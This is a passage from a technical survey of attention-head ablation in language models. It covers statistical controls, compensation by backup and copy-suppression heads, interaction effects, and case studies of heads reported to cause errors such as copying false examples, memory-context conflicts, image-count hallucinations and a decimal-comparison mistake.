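They conclude that how far a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. The drop in Qwen-7B is probably real, but the evidence for this wider claim is weak. An interval that excludes zero in one model and includes it in another does not show that the effects differ. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference between Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B is about −2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −8 to +3, which is consistent with the failed direction having the same effect as the successful one. The difference between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is clearer, at −6.2 points with an interval of about −11 to −1, but these models differ in family as well as in how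 well the direction predicts flips. The estimates also do not follow the order of the AUROC scores.

Aamir and Bin Adil treat the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B as a negative control. That null result is weak evidence of how Qwen-7B would respond to the removal of an arbitrary direction, and they did not remove a random one from Qwen-7B. The selection problem also applies, because they measured the ablation only on answers that were initially right. If the ablation made the model less likely to change any answer, it would reduce useful corrections as well as flips. Without ablation, Qwen-7B changed 18.3% of right answers to wrong and 19.4% of wrong answers to right. Measuring the second rate under ablation would show whether the model had become more accurate under pressure or just less likely to change its answers.

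In one study, researchers ran every model in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding alone changed the verdict in 11.6% and 10.4% of episodes under two common 16-bit formats. Changes in opposite directions may largely cancel in an overall rate, but they can't cancel in a set of cases chosen for being errors, where every change to a right answer counts as a repair. Llama-8B also fell into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes in the ablation software, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in the researchers' usual software. A researcher should therefore use the same software and precision to select the errors, run the baseline and run the ablation.

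### Correcting for the search

Aamir and Bin Adil also searched for individual heads whose outputs predicted flips, testing up to 1,920 heads per model. By chance, about 96 of 1,920 heads would pass a test that gives false positives 5% of the time. To correct for this, they shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the highest AUROC of any head each time. They counted a head as predictive only if its AUROC on the real labels beat 95% of those maxima.

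In Qwen-1.5B, the best of 336 heads reached an AUROC of 0.677, just below the 0.678 threshold from the shuffled labels. A score that high could easily arise by chance, even though it exceeds the residual stream's 0.632. In Qwen-7B, the best head reached 0.840 against a threshold of 0.821, and 12 heads cleared it. The planned gate also required each head to exceed its own shuffled mean by two standard deviations, which was 0.924 for the best head, so the model failed the gate. Individual heads produced extreme shuffled scores more often than a normal distribution would, which made the standard deviation a poor guide. Aamir and Bin Adil report the failure as their main result, alongside the result from the first threshold.

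Shuffling can rule out chance as an explanation, but it can't rule out a confound. In Qwen-7B, 57.1% of the heads in the first layer exceeded the thresholds that shuffling set for them, even though little processing of the text happens that early. Any two episodes with the same question had different kinds of objection, so these heads could have been responding to the wording.

Holm's method is a simple way to correct for testing a fixed list of hypotheses. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. Shan listed 36 possible transfers in advance. Five passed in the first set of data and three in the second, but only one passed in both, with a p-value of 0.0002 before correction and 0.007 after.

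*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, applying common methods to its activations on 300 film-review sentences. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

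Correcting for the number of tests addresses the correlations but not the probe's accuracy. A network with random weights can preserve information about which words are in a sentence, and the words reveal its tone, so researchers have to compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an untrained network as well as with chance. Milder controls reset the weights of one block, use a partly trained version of the model, or rotate the activations at random. These controls suit methods that search for an explanation, such as probes and learned subspaces. They are less useful for testing whether a head is necessary for an error, because an untrained model doesn't make that error in any meaningful sense.

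The number of random controls limits how strong a result can be. If k of B random controls do at least as well as the real intervention, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Li and Li used 59 random vectors in three of their models, and none matched the fitted vector, so p was 1/60, or 0.017. A researcher correcting for 36 hypotheses might need 719 controls to get an adjusted p-value of 0.05.

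### Counting independent cases

Several answers to one question are not independent cases, because a question that leads to one flip is likely to lead to others. If each question provides m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, n answers are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 150 questions, four answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 answers are worth about 240. In a study of determinants, solutions to the same matrix belong together, as do several sign errors in one solution.

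Aamir and Bin Adil calculated their intervals with a bootstrap that keeps all answers to the same question together. For 150 questions, it draws 150 at random with replacement, includes every answer to each one drawn, and recalculates the effect. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 2,000 repetitions. The choice of unit can determine whether a result looks significant. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the p-value was 0.033 when each test item counted separately and 0.052 when related prompts counted as one, although the estimated effect was larger in the second analysis.

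Jalal-Kamali compared paired answers with and without an ablation using McNemar's exact test, which uses only the cases that changed. With 12 repairs and 3 breakages, it gives p = 0.035. The test assumes that an ablation with no real effect would cause as many repairs as breakages. This is false on a set with far more errors than correct answers, because random damage also produces more repairs than breakages there. It is then better to test whether ablating the chosen head or direction gives a larger net gain than ablating its matched controls.

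Researchers could use any of these choices to reach a favourable result, so some register them before collecting data, as Agarwal and colleagues did for their sign-error tests. A useful plan specifies the cases, the intervention, the controls, the measure and the result that would count as failure. Li and Li set ten conditions for claiming a repair, some of which applied to the confidence intervals as well as the estimates. Of the three models they tested under these rules, only Qwen3-8B met all ten. The other two had promising averages, but their intervals were too wide.

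Aamir and Bin Adil published their plan along with a list of departures from it. They had predicted that, in models of every size, objections would change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but this was false for the largest Qwen model. The plan also required an ablation in any model that passed the gate, including Qwen-14B, whose direction had an AUROC of 0.720. They postponed the Qwen-14B run because of a spending limit set in advance. They expect the ablation to have no effect. The run would be the first test of their claim about the gate on a model they had not used to form that claim.

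## When other components compensate for the one removed

A head can contribute to an error in the original run and still have almost no measured effect when a researcher removes it, because other components can compensate. A near-zero total effect therefore shows only that the model can reach the same output without the head.

Removing a head that contributes to an error can have little or no effect in three situations. In the first, heads A and B both write a signal for a minus sign, and a later MLP layer adds 3.0 to the minus sign's lead if it detects the signal at any strength. Removing A changes nothing because B's signal remains. The two heads are redundant writers, and both were active before the removal. In the second, A adds 2.0 to the lead directly, and B is a backup head that adds 1.8 only when A is removed. In the third, A again adds 2.0, but B opposes it by subtracting 1.8 and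 stops when A is removed. In both the second and third situations, removing A lowers the lead by only 0.2.

### Backup and opposing heads in GPT-2 small

While checking their account of the John and Mary task, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with means, and the right name's lead fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with the name movers removed, they found other heads raising the right name's logit instead. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In ordinary runs, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

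Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the name movers reduced the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so the backup heads were already contributing before the removal. Holding them at their original outputs while the name movers were missing reduced the lead by a further 0.57 logits. This is only about half of the 1.11 that the backup heads had gained, so other components presumably compensated for the frozen backups.

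The two heads that lower the right name's logit, 10.7 and 11.10, also contribute to the recovery. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that on ordinary web text, when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Deleting everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

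After the name movers were ablated, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. These heads attend more to a name when the name movers predict it, so without the name movers they suppress it less. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers predict, so without the name movers they copy it more. Both changes increase the correct name's lead. The same could happen with an error. If a model wrongly repeats a number from earlier in its solution, a copy-suppressing head will probably suppress the repetition, and ablating the head that copied the number will also weaken that suppression.

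### From one task to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not required, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it still compensated. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the predicted token. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

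They then ablated every layer on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, rather than from new heads taking over.

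Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

compensation = total effect − direct effect.

If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 to a token's logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. One study replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and averaged the compensation over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. It found compensation for the removal of many heads in later layers, in models of several families and sizes.

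Compensation varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. It sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating a head that supported a token raised that token's logit. In a study of errors, a head that supported the wrong token could therefore appear to have opposed it. The neurons that compensated also varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron in the last MLP layer was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

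Part of the compensation needs no head or neuron to respond at all, because the final normalisation usually enlarges the remaining contributions after an ablation. If ℓ is the token's original logit, d the direct effect and s the old divisor over the new one, then with no other response

change in logit = (s − 1)ℓ + s·d.

With ℓ = 15, d = −0.5 and s = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this estimate as rough because they had to limit extreme ratios to between 0 and 100%.

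Normalisation is likely to offset a smaller share of the direct effect on a logit difference. If the wrong token leads by 3.0 and the other numbers stay the same, the lead changes by 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, so normalisation offsets about 12% of the direct effect. Normalisation also can't reverse the lead, because it multiplies all logit differences by the same positive number.

It is still unclear why models compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same function, and that the first to perform it produces a signal that it has been done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head performs the function instead. As evidence, they report that backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But they also note that some common kinds of head, including induction heads, do not seem to have such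 backups.

Further training can change how much other components compensate. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one name mover, head 9.9, grew steadily as GPT-2 small was trained further on the John and Mary task. An ablation result from a base model may therefore not hold after fine-tuning.

### Measurements from 2026

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of compensation on prompts of the John and Mary type. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the lost direct contribution into four parts:

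direct contribution lost = fall in the lead + suppression released + response of other components + effect of normalisation.

Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the model to compensate by 0.97 logits. Copy-suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing less, other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14.

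They also compared six Pythia models when ablation directly removed 0.5 logits from the lead. In the 410-million-parameter model, other components restored about 0.55 logits, so the lead ended slightly higher than before the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead fell by about 0.38. One reason is that copy-suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so weakening their suppression could restore less of the lead in the large model. Other attention heads also responded less in the larger model. These results cover one simple task, so they don't show that large models compensate less in general.

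Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether any component really switches on after an ablation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, and they varied the strength λ of the signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the neuron has its original value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the judgement:

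contribution = c + γλ.

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the directions and was negative for 52, meaning their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and λ = −½ fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only reveals a compensating response that was present all along.

The evidence supports a gradual response better than a sudden switch, at least on this task. But a direction that responds gradually can still either act as a backup or oppose the judgement. If c = 0.9 and γ = −0.9, the direction contributes nothing in the original run and 0.9 at λ = 0, as a backup would. If c = 0 and γ = −0.9, it opposes the judgement by 0.9 in the original run and contributes nothing at λ = 0. Seven heads in the John and Mary circuit had negative slopes, which fits either description.

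The same framework shows why compensation can depend on the replacement value. If a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement reverses the signal and doubles it (λ = −2). On the false statement, zero is on the same side of the midpoint as the original value but twice as far away, so the signal doubles without reversing (λ = 2). A component with a negative slope then contributes more in the first case and less in the second.

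### Detecting compensation

The simplest check compares the direct effect of removing a head with the total effect. If the two differ, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding one group of later components at their original outputs. If the wrong token's lead then falls much further than it did in the first ablation, that group was compensating. The group's contributions in the original run show whether it had little effect before the ablation, already pushed in the same direction as the head, or pushed against it.

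This check does not detect redundant writers. In the first example, A affects the logits only through the later MLP layer, so its direct and total effects are both zero. Removing A does not change B's output, so freezing B makes no difference. The redundancy appears only when the researcher removes A and B together.

The interaction term measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects:

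I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

For example, a wrong token might lead the right one by 3.0 logits. Removing either of two heads lowers the lead by 0.2, to 2.8, so adding the two effects predicts a lead of 2.6 when both are removed. Removing both actually lowers it by 4.0, to −1.0, and the model writes the right token. The interaction is −4.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −3.6.

The interaction alone does not identify the type of compensation, as the three opening examples show:

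| Role of B | Direct effect of removing A | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant writer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Backup head | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Opposing component | −2.0 | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The backup and the opponent have the same interaction with A, but removing the opponent alone strengthens the error.

Comparing the sign of the interaction across studies requires care. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same formula but records effects as positive numbers, and calls a negative interaction "redundancy". In AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, the separate effects of ablating attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs added up to 7.63, and the effect of ablating both together was 1.81 smaller than that sum. The two effects overlapped, as they would if the parts were successive steps of one process.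 With redundant writers and backups, the joint effect is instead larger than the sum.

Whether heads seem to compensate for each other also depends on whether the effect is measured in logits or in flipped answers. Suppose an answer leads by 3.0 logits and two heads each contribute 2.0 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1.0, and removing both leaves −1.0. The interaction in logits is zero, but only the joint ablation flips the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports a result that may partly fit this pattern. In the image-and-text model Qwen-VL 7B, for 85.5% of the answers that flipped when 21 heads were ablated together, ablating any single head was not enough to flip the answer. Single ablations still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the flips alone do not show that other heads compensated.

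### Searching for sets of heads

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads and about 13 million pairs, and testing all the pairs on 200 cases would take 2.6 billion runs. The number of possible sets doubles with every head added, so exhaustive testing is feasible only for a short list of heads.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem when testing whether their 26-head circuit was complete. If it was, removing any set of its heads should affect the isolated circuit and the full model similarly. They tried random sets, whole classes such as the name movers, and sets built greedily by adding whichever head most increased the discrepancy. Random sets and whole classes revealed only small discrepancies, so those tests alone would have made the circuit look complete. The greedy search found a discrepancy of 3.09 logits, or 87% of the full model's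 lead.

A greedy search for the cause of an error removes the head whose removal weakens the wrong token most, then retests the remaining heads and repeats. Choosing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 runs per case. The retesting is essential for finding backup heads, because each has little effect when removed alone. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer runs. It ranks heads once by their separate effects, adds them to a set in that order until the target behaviour appears, and then prunes the set. This ranking can leave two redundant heads near the bottom, and even the greedy search can miss them if neither has any effect alone.

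If a researcher already knows some of the heads involved, Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, can look for their backups. It ablates every other head once in the ordinary model and once with the known heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effects grow. For two known heads s and t, the effect of a candidate u after their removal is

E(u | s, t removed) = E(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t),

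where the last term is whatever the pairs do not explain. Two ablations of u therefore capture all its interactions with the known heads without testing every combination.

When given the three name movers, conditional co-ablation ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the two names scored slightly higher, at 97.1%, though Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way. A study of errors can use this simpler ranking because the right and wrong tokens are known. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Across 12 tests, the average rank correlation between conditional co-ablation scores and measured compensation was only 0.12.

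Learned masks, such as the gates in Causal Head Gating, can find sets of heads without testing each set separately. Another approach uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is computed by removing heads in many random orders and averaging the change each head causes when removed. In the two-head example, each head causes a change of −0.2 if removed first and −3.8 if removed second, so each has a Shapley value of −2.0. Both heads now look important, and their values add up to the joint effect of −4.0.

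Removing GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time in a random order takes 144 runs, so averaging each head's effect over 100 orders takes 14,400 runs per case. Most removals also happen after many other heads have been removed, when the model may no longer work properly. It is more useful to restrict the averaging to a short list of heads and leave the rest of the model intact. The averages still don't show which heads compensate for each other, so the researcher has to ablate the likely partners together.

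### When a joint ablation damages the whole model

General damage to the model could produce a large joint effect, and also a large interaction if the model tolerates losing one head but not several.

Ablating random sets of heads of the same size can test whether general damage explains the effect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws five random sets for every number of heads it ablates, excluding the heads under study. When testing whether head B backs up head A, the control should remove A along with a random head from B's layer. Suppose removing A and B together lowers the wrong token's lead by 4.0. If removing A with most random heads lowers it by about as much, B is not special. If those pairs typically lower it by only 0.3, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

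Gong and colleagues also tested whether any equally harmful ablation would reveal the backup name movers. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's predictions. When they removed these sets instead, conditional co-ablation ranked a known backup above another head only 40% of the time, worse than chance. The backups therefore responded specifically to the loss of the name movers.

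Controls become harder to build as the set of removed heads grows. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies the heads that help models continue repeated text. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of repetition by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model, so the study also removed much larger groups of connected heads. In Pythia-2.8B, removing one such group, 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, reduced the benefit by 97.1%. Removing 443 of the remaining heads reduced it by only 2.9%, so the number of heads removed cannot alone explain the result.

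The group's effect might still come from the layers its heads are in, rather than from those particular heads. The group included more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no non-overlapping set could match its distribution across layers. Ablating a layer-matched set that shared 222 heads with the group removed 90.5% of the benefit, but the shared heads could have caused most of that loss. Pruning a large set to the few heads that still change the error allows non-overlapping controls from the same layers.

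## Attention heads reported to cause errors

Several studies have traced one kind of error to a few attention heads and tried to fix it by removing those heads. In most of these cases, the model repeats a false statement from its prompt but answers correctly without it. Such errors suit ablation because the prompt without the false statement can serve as the counterfactual input.

### Copying false examples

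A prompt can include solved examples to show a model how to do a task. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with systematically wrong labels, such as "sport" for every vegetable. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy across 14 text-classification tasks when the labels were correct and 37.4% when they were wrong.

Logit-lens accuracy in GPT-J was similar in both conditions up to about layer 13 of 28, then diverged. Zeroing all 192 heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong labels to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLP layers there left it at 38.0%. The late heads therefore seemed to cause the errors in GPT-J, although the same ablation did not help GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

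To find individual heads, Halawi and colleagues measured how strongly each one attended from a new item to the labels of earlier examples:

score = A_same − A_other / (number of labels − 1).

A_same is the head's total attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item, and A_other is its total attention to the remaining labels. With three labels, a head with an A_same of 0.6 and an A_other of 0.2 scores 0.5. They calculated the scores on a toy task that was not one of the 14 and zeroed the five highest-scoring heads.

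Removing the five heads narrowed the accuracy gap between right and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were right. Zeroing all 192 late heads had narrowed the average gap by about 40%. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The heads were chosen using only the toy task, so all 14 tasks were held out. On the toy task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, whereas 100 random sets of five averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

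Zeroing the heads helped less when only half of the labels were wrong. It narrowed the gap by 15.1% on average, and the gap grew in some tasks. Halawi and colleagues note that zeroing may push the model off-distribution, and they suggest trying mean replacement instead.

Accuracy with correct labels may also understate the harm from zeroing the copying heads, because following unusual examples is sometimes the right thing to do. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts whose examples add one to every sum, so that the expected answer to the next sum is also one too high. It identifies two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples. It warns that zeroing the copying heads could harm useful abilities, since the heads it studied help models decode a cipher and add in base 8.

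### Memory against context

A prompt can also contradict a fact that the model learned in training. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence. With the false sentence included, eight models with up to 13 billion parameters gave the remembered answer only 49.7% of the time on average.

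They used path patching to find "context heads", which retrieve the answer in the prompt, and "memory heads", which recall the answer learned in training. To find context heads, they replaced "Rome" with a placeholder token and copied activations from that run into the original run, one head at a time. To find memory heads, they replaced the country's name instead. They then zeroed the heads that worked against the desired answer, usually about 5% of all heads.

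Jin and colleagues tested cases where the remembered answer was true and the prompt's answer was false. Removing heads that opposed the remembered answer corrected errors, raising that answer's share to 93.7%. Removing heads that opposed the prompt's answer raised the false answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. If the memory were outdated and the prompt accurate, removing the heads that opposed the remembered answer would cause errors.

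The researchers chose the heads using questions about capitals, then tested whether the effect carried over to questions about official languages, countries and continents. The remembered answer became more common in all 24 combinations of model and subject, but the gain ranged from 0.5 to 69.6 percentage points. Some interventions mainly replaced one error with another. When Llama 2 13B answered questions about continents, the false answer's share fell from 93.3% to 45.4%, but the true answer's share rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. The remaining 43% of answers were neither.

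Jin and colleagues compared their heads with ones chosen by a gradient-based score. Pruning the latter had less effect on capitals, so the choice of heads mattered. They did not report the effect of pruning random heads. They also tested three models on real questions with retrieved passages. The average gain they report, 6.2 points, matches their figures for pruning combined with an instruction to use the passages. Pruning alone gained 4.8 points. They did not explore how pruning affects the models' other abilities.

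Jin and colleagues suggested that no head supports both memory and context, but *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that one component can contribute to both. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a review of this research, heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly. A head that favours memory on one set of prompts may therefore favour context on another, and removing it may not reliably push the model towards either.

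### False statements about images

Vision-language models combine a language model with a component that turns images into additional tokens. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests what three such models do when a prompt overstates a count, such as by asking them to describe "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. When the image contained more than four objects, the models usually adopted the false number, even though they had counted the objects correctly when asked directly.

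The researchers ablated each head separately and ranked the heads by how often this changed the false number to the true one. Ablating the best single head did so in 31% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. They then ablated the top one, three, five or ten heads together and kept the most effective number of heads for each model. Ablating three heads in Qwen2-VL corrected the answer in 67% of cases, but ablating ten corrected it in only 3%, probably because ablating the larger set disrupted text generation in general.

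The results for the chosen sets were as follows:

| Response to the misleading prompt | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, no ablation | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads from the same layers removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, chosen heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, no ablation | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, random heads from the same layers removed | 48.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% |
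| True number, chosen heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Some responses lost the false number without gaining the true one. In Qwen2-VL, the share of responses with the false number fell by 53 percentage points and the share with the true number rose by 33, so the share with neither rose from 6% to 26%.

The replacement value complicates the explanation. The researchers replaced a head's output at every position with its average over all positions in the same input. An image often takes up several hundred tokens, so this average mostly reflects the head's output at image positions. Copying it to the text positions removes the head's information about the false number but may also add information about the image. Using an average over other images and prompts instead would help separate the two effects.

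The method section describes no separate set of images for choosing the heads. They may have been chosen on the same images used to test them, which could have inflated the counting results. A second task is a better test because the researchers reused the same heads with prompts that stated the wrong colour for an object. The share of responses that repeated the false colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The researchers did not report random ablations for this task.

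The measured side effects were small. Accuracy on direct counting questions changed by −0.9 to +4.4 points, and scores on two general benchmarks by −1.7 to +1.0. The researchers also asked the models to repeat a true sentence about an image, a task where copying is correct. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96%, and the other two models' scores did not change.

These heads may come from the language model rather than from the training that connects it to images. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both use the language model Qwen2, and they share their two highest-ranked heads and half of their top ten. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from LLaVA-1.5. Sun and colleagues removed heads one at a time and selected the 20 whose removal most reduced the probability of naming objects absent from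 the image. These 20 heads gave text 5.1 times as much total attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times for the 20 least influential heads. The attention patterns of the selected heads also stayed closer to those of the original language model. Sun and colleagues then rebalanced attention instead of removing heads, so their improvements do not show what ablation would repair.

### Heads that drive an error and heads that resist it

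Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, looked for heads that promote or counteract errors when a question conflicts with an image. Each misleading question assumed something that the image contradicted, such as the presence of an absent object, and was paired with a neutral question about the same image. They measured the logit difference between the false and the true answer in the misleading run, then copied in one head's activation from the neutral run. The head had been promoting the error if the false answer's lead fell, and counteracting it if the lead rose.

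One study used 256 training cases to choose heads in each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effects driving the error added up to about 1.5 times those resisting it but were spread over more heads. On average, the five strongest heads accounted for 14% of the total driving effect and 27% of the total resisting effect.

Jiang and colleagues then zeroed the heads while the models answered 500 held-out questions. In all five models, removing driving heads lowered the rate of false answers, and removing resisting heads raised it. Removing five random sets of the same size left the rate near its original level on average. When they removed equal numbers of driving and resisting heads, the rate was between the two results and often at or above its original level. A set that mixes the two kinds can therefore appear unimportant even when both kinds have large effects.

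Across all questions about objects, removing the driving heads cut false answers from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3. In every model, removing the same heads also reduced errors about objects' attributes and relations, and errors on a second benchmark, by 3.2 to 32.4 points. The main weakness is that the random heads used for comparison came from all layers, while the driving heads are mostly in the middle and later layers.

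To limit the cost, Jiang and colleagues built a version that removes the driving heads only when a classifier detects a conflict between text and image. Accuracy on neutral questions still fell by between 0.1 and 6.5 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users ask misleading questions. In LLaVA-7B, false answers to misleading questions fell by 18.8 points and accuracy on neutral ones by 6.5. Even if every avoided false answer became a right one, overall accuracy would improve only if at least

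6.5 / (6.5 + 18.8) = 26%

of questions were misleading. For Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold is about 9%. A language model that graded the overall quality of the answers did not give any of the five models a higher average score after the intervention.

### Heads that respond to irrelevant details

Some errors depend on a detail that should not matter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* gives an example in which a stew is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the stew gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", but fewer than 1% of people chose it. When the question used a coffee instead of a stew, 79% answered correctly. Language models were similarly sensitive to such details.

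To find the heads behind this pattern, the researchers wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed the relation that determines the answer, such as replacing "north" with "south", and three changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They patched each head's activation from each variant into the original run. They called a head content-sensitive if patching from the irrelevant variants affected the logit difference more than patching from the relevant ones.

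Zeroing the content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B reduced the correlation between its answers and human accuracy more than zeroing random heads or relation-sensitive heads did. Across 15 models, zeroing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the right answer's lead more than the other ablations did, so it is not a repair. The heads evidently help produce right answers as well as wrong ones.

The result is also weaker evidence of a specific cause than the comparison with random heads suggests. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. The researchers also chose and tested the heads on the same problems. When they repeated the experiment with new problems, they selected heads afresh.

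### Do eight even-numbered heads repair a decimal comparison?

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The model always chose 9.11 when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it. With only "Answer:" after the question, it always chose 9.8. When Sandoval copied the attention at layer 10 from the correct run into the incorrect one, the model answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. Copying in the opposite direction produced the error in all 1,000.

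The layer has 32 heads. According to Sandoval, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for a perfect repair, seven or fewer always failed, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. Sandoval concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do something incompatible with the task.

The 1,000 trials amount to a single case because they repeat one prompt at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The reported 95% confidence interval, 99.7% to 100%, shows at most that the computation is repeatable and gives no evidence about other numbers. An appendix also gives error rates such as 5%, 25% and 95% for models that Sandoval ran ten times each, but ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%.

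Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers:

| Numbers | Answer in the "Q: … A:" format | Success of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | not applicable |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | 0% |

The error occurred in two of the five pairs, and the intervention repaired one of them. But Sandoval writes that the intervention succeeds whenever the error appears, in "80% of tested pairs", and elsewhere counts four of the five pairs as successes. Sandoval suggests that the model may tokenize two-digit numbers differently, which might explain the failure on 10.9 and 10.11.

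Other parts of the account contradict each other:

| Point | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| One even-numbered head alone | repairs the error every time | never repairs it |
| Number of heads required | all 32 | any eight even-numbered ones |
| The question between "Q:" and "A:" | always gives the wrong answer | always gives the right answer |
| Error rate with the official chat template | 100% | 95% |
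| What the intervention copies | attention weights | the attention block's output |

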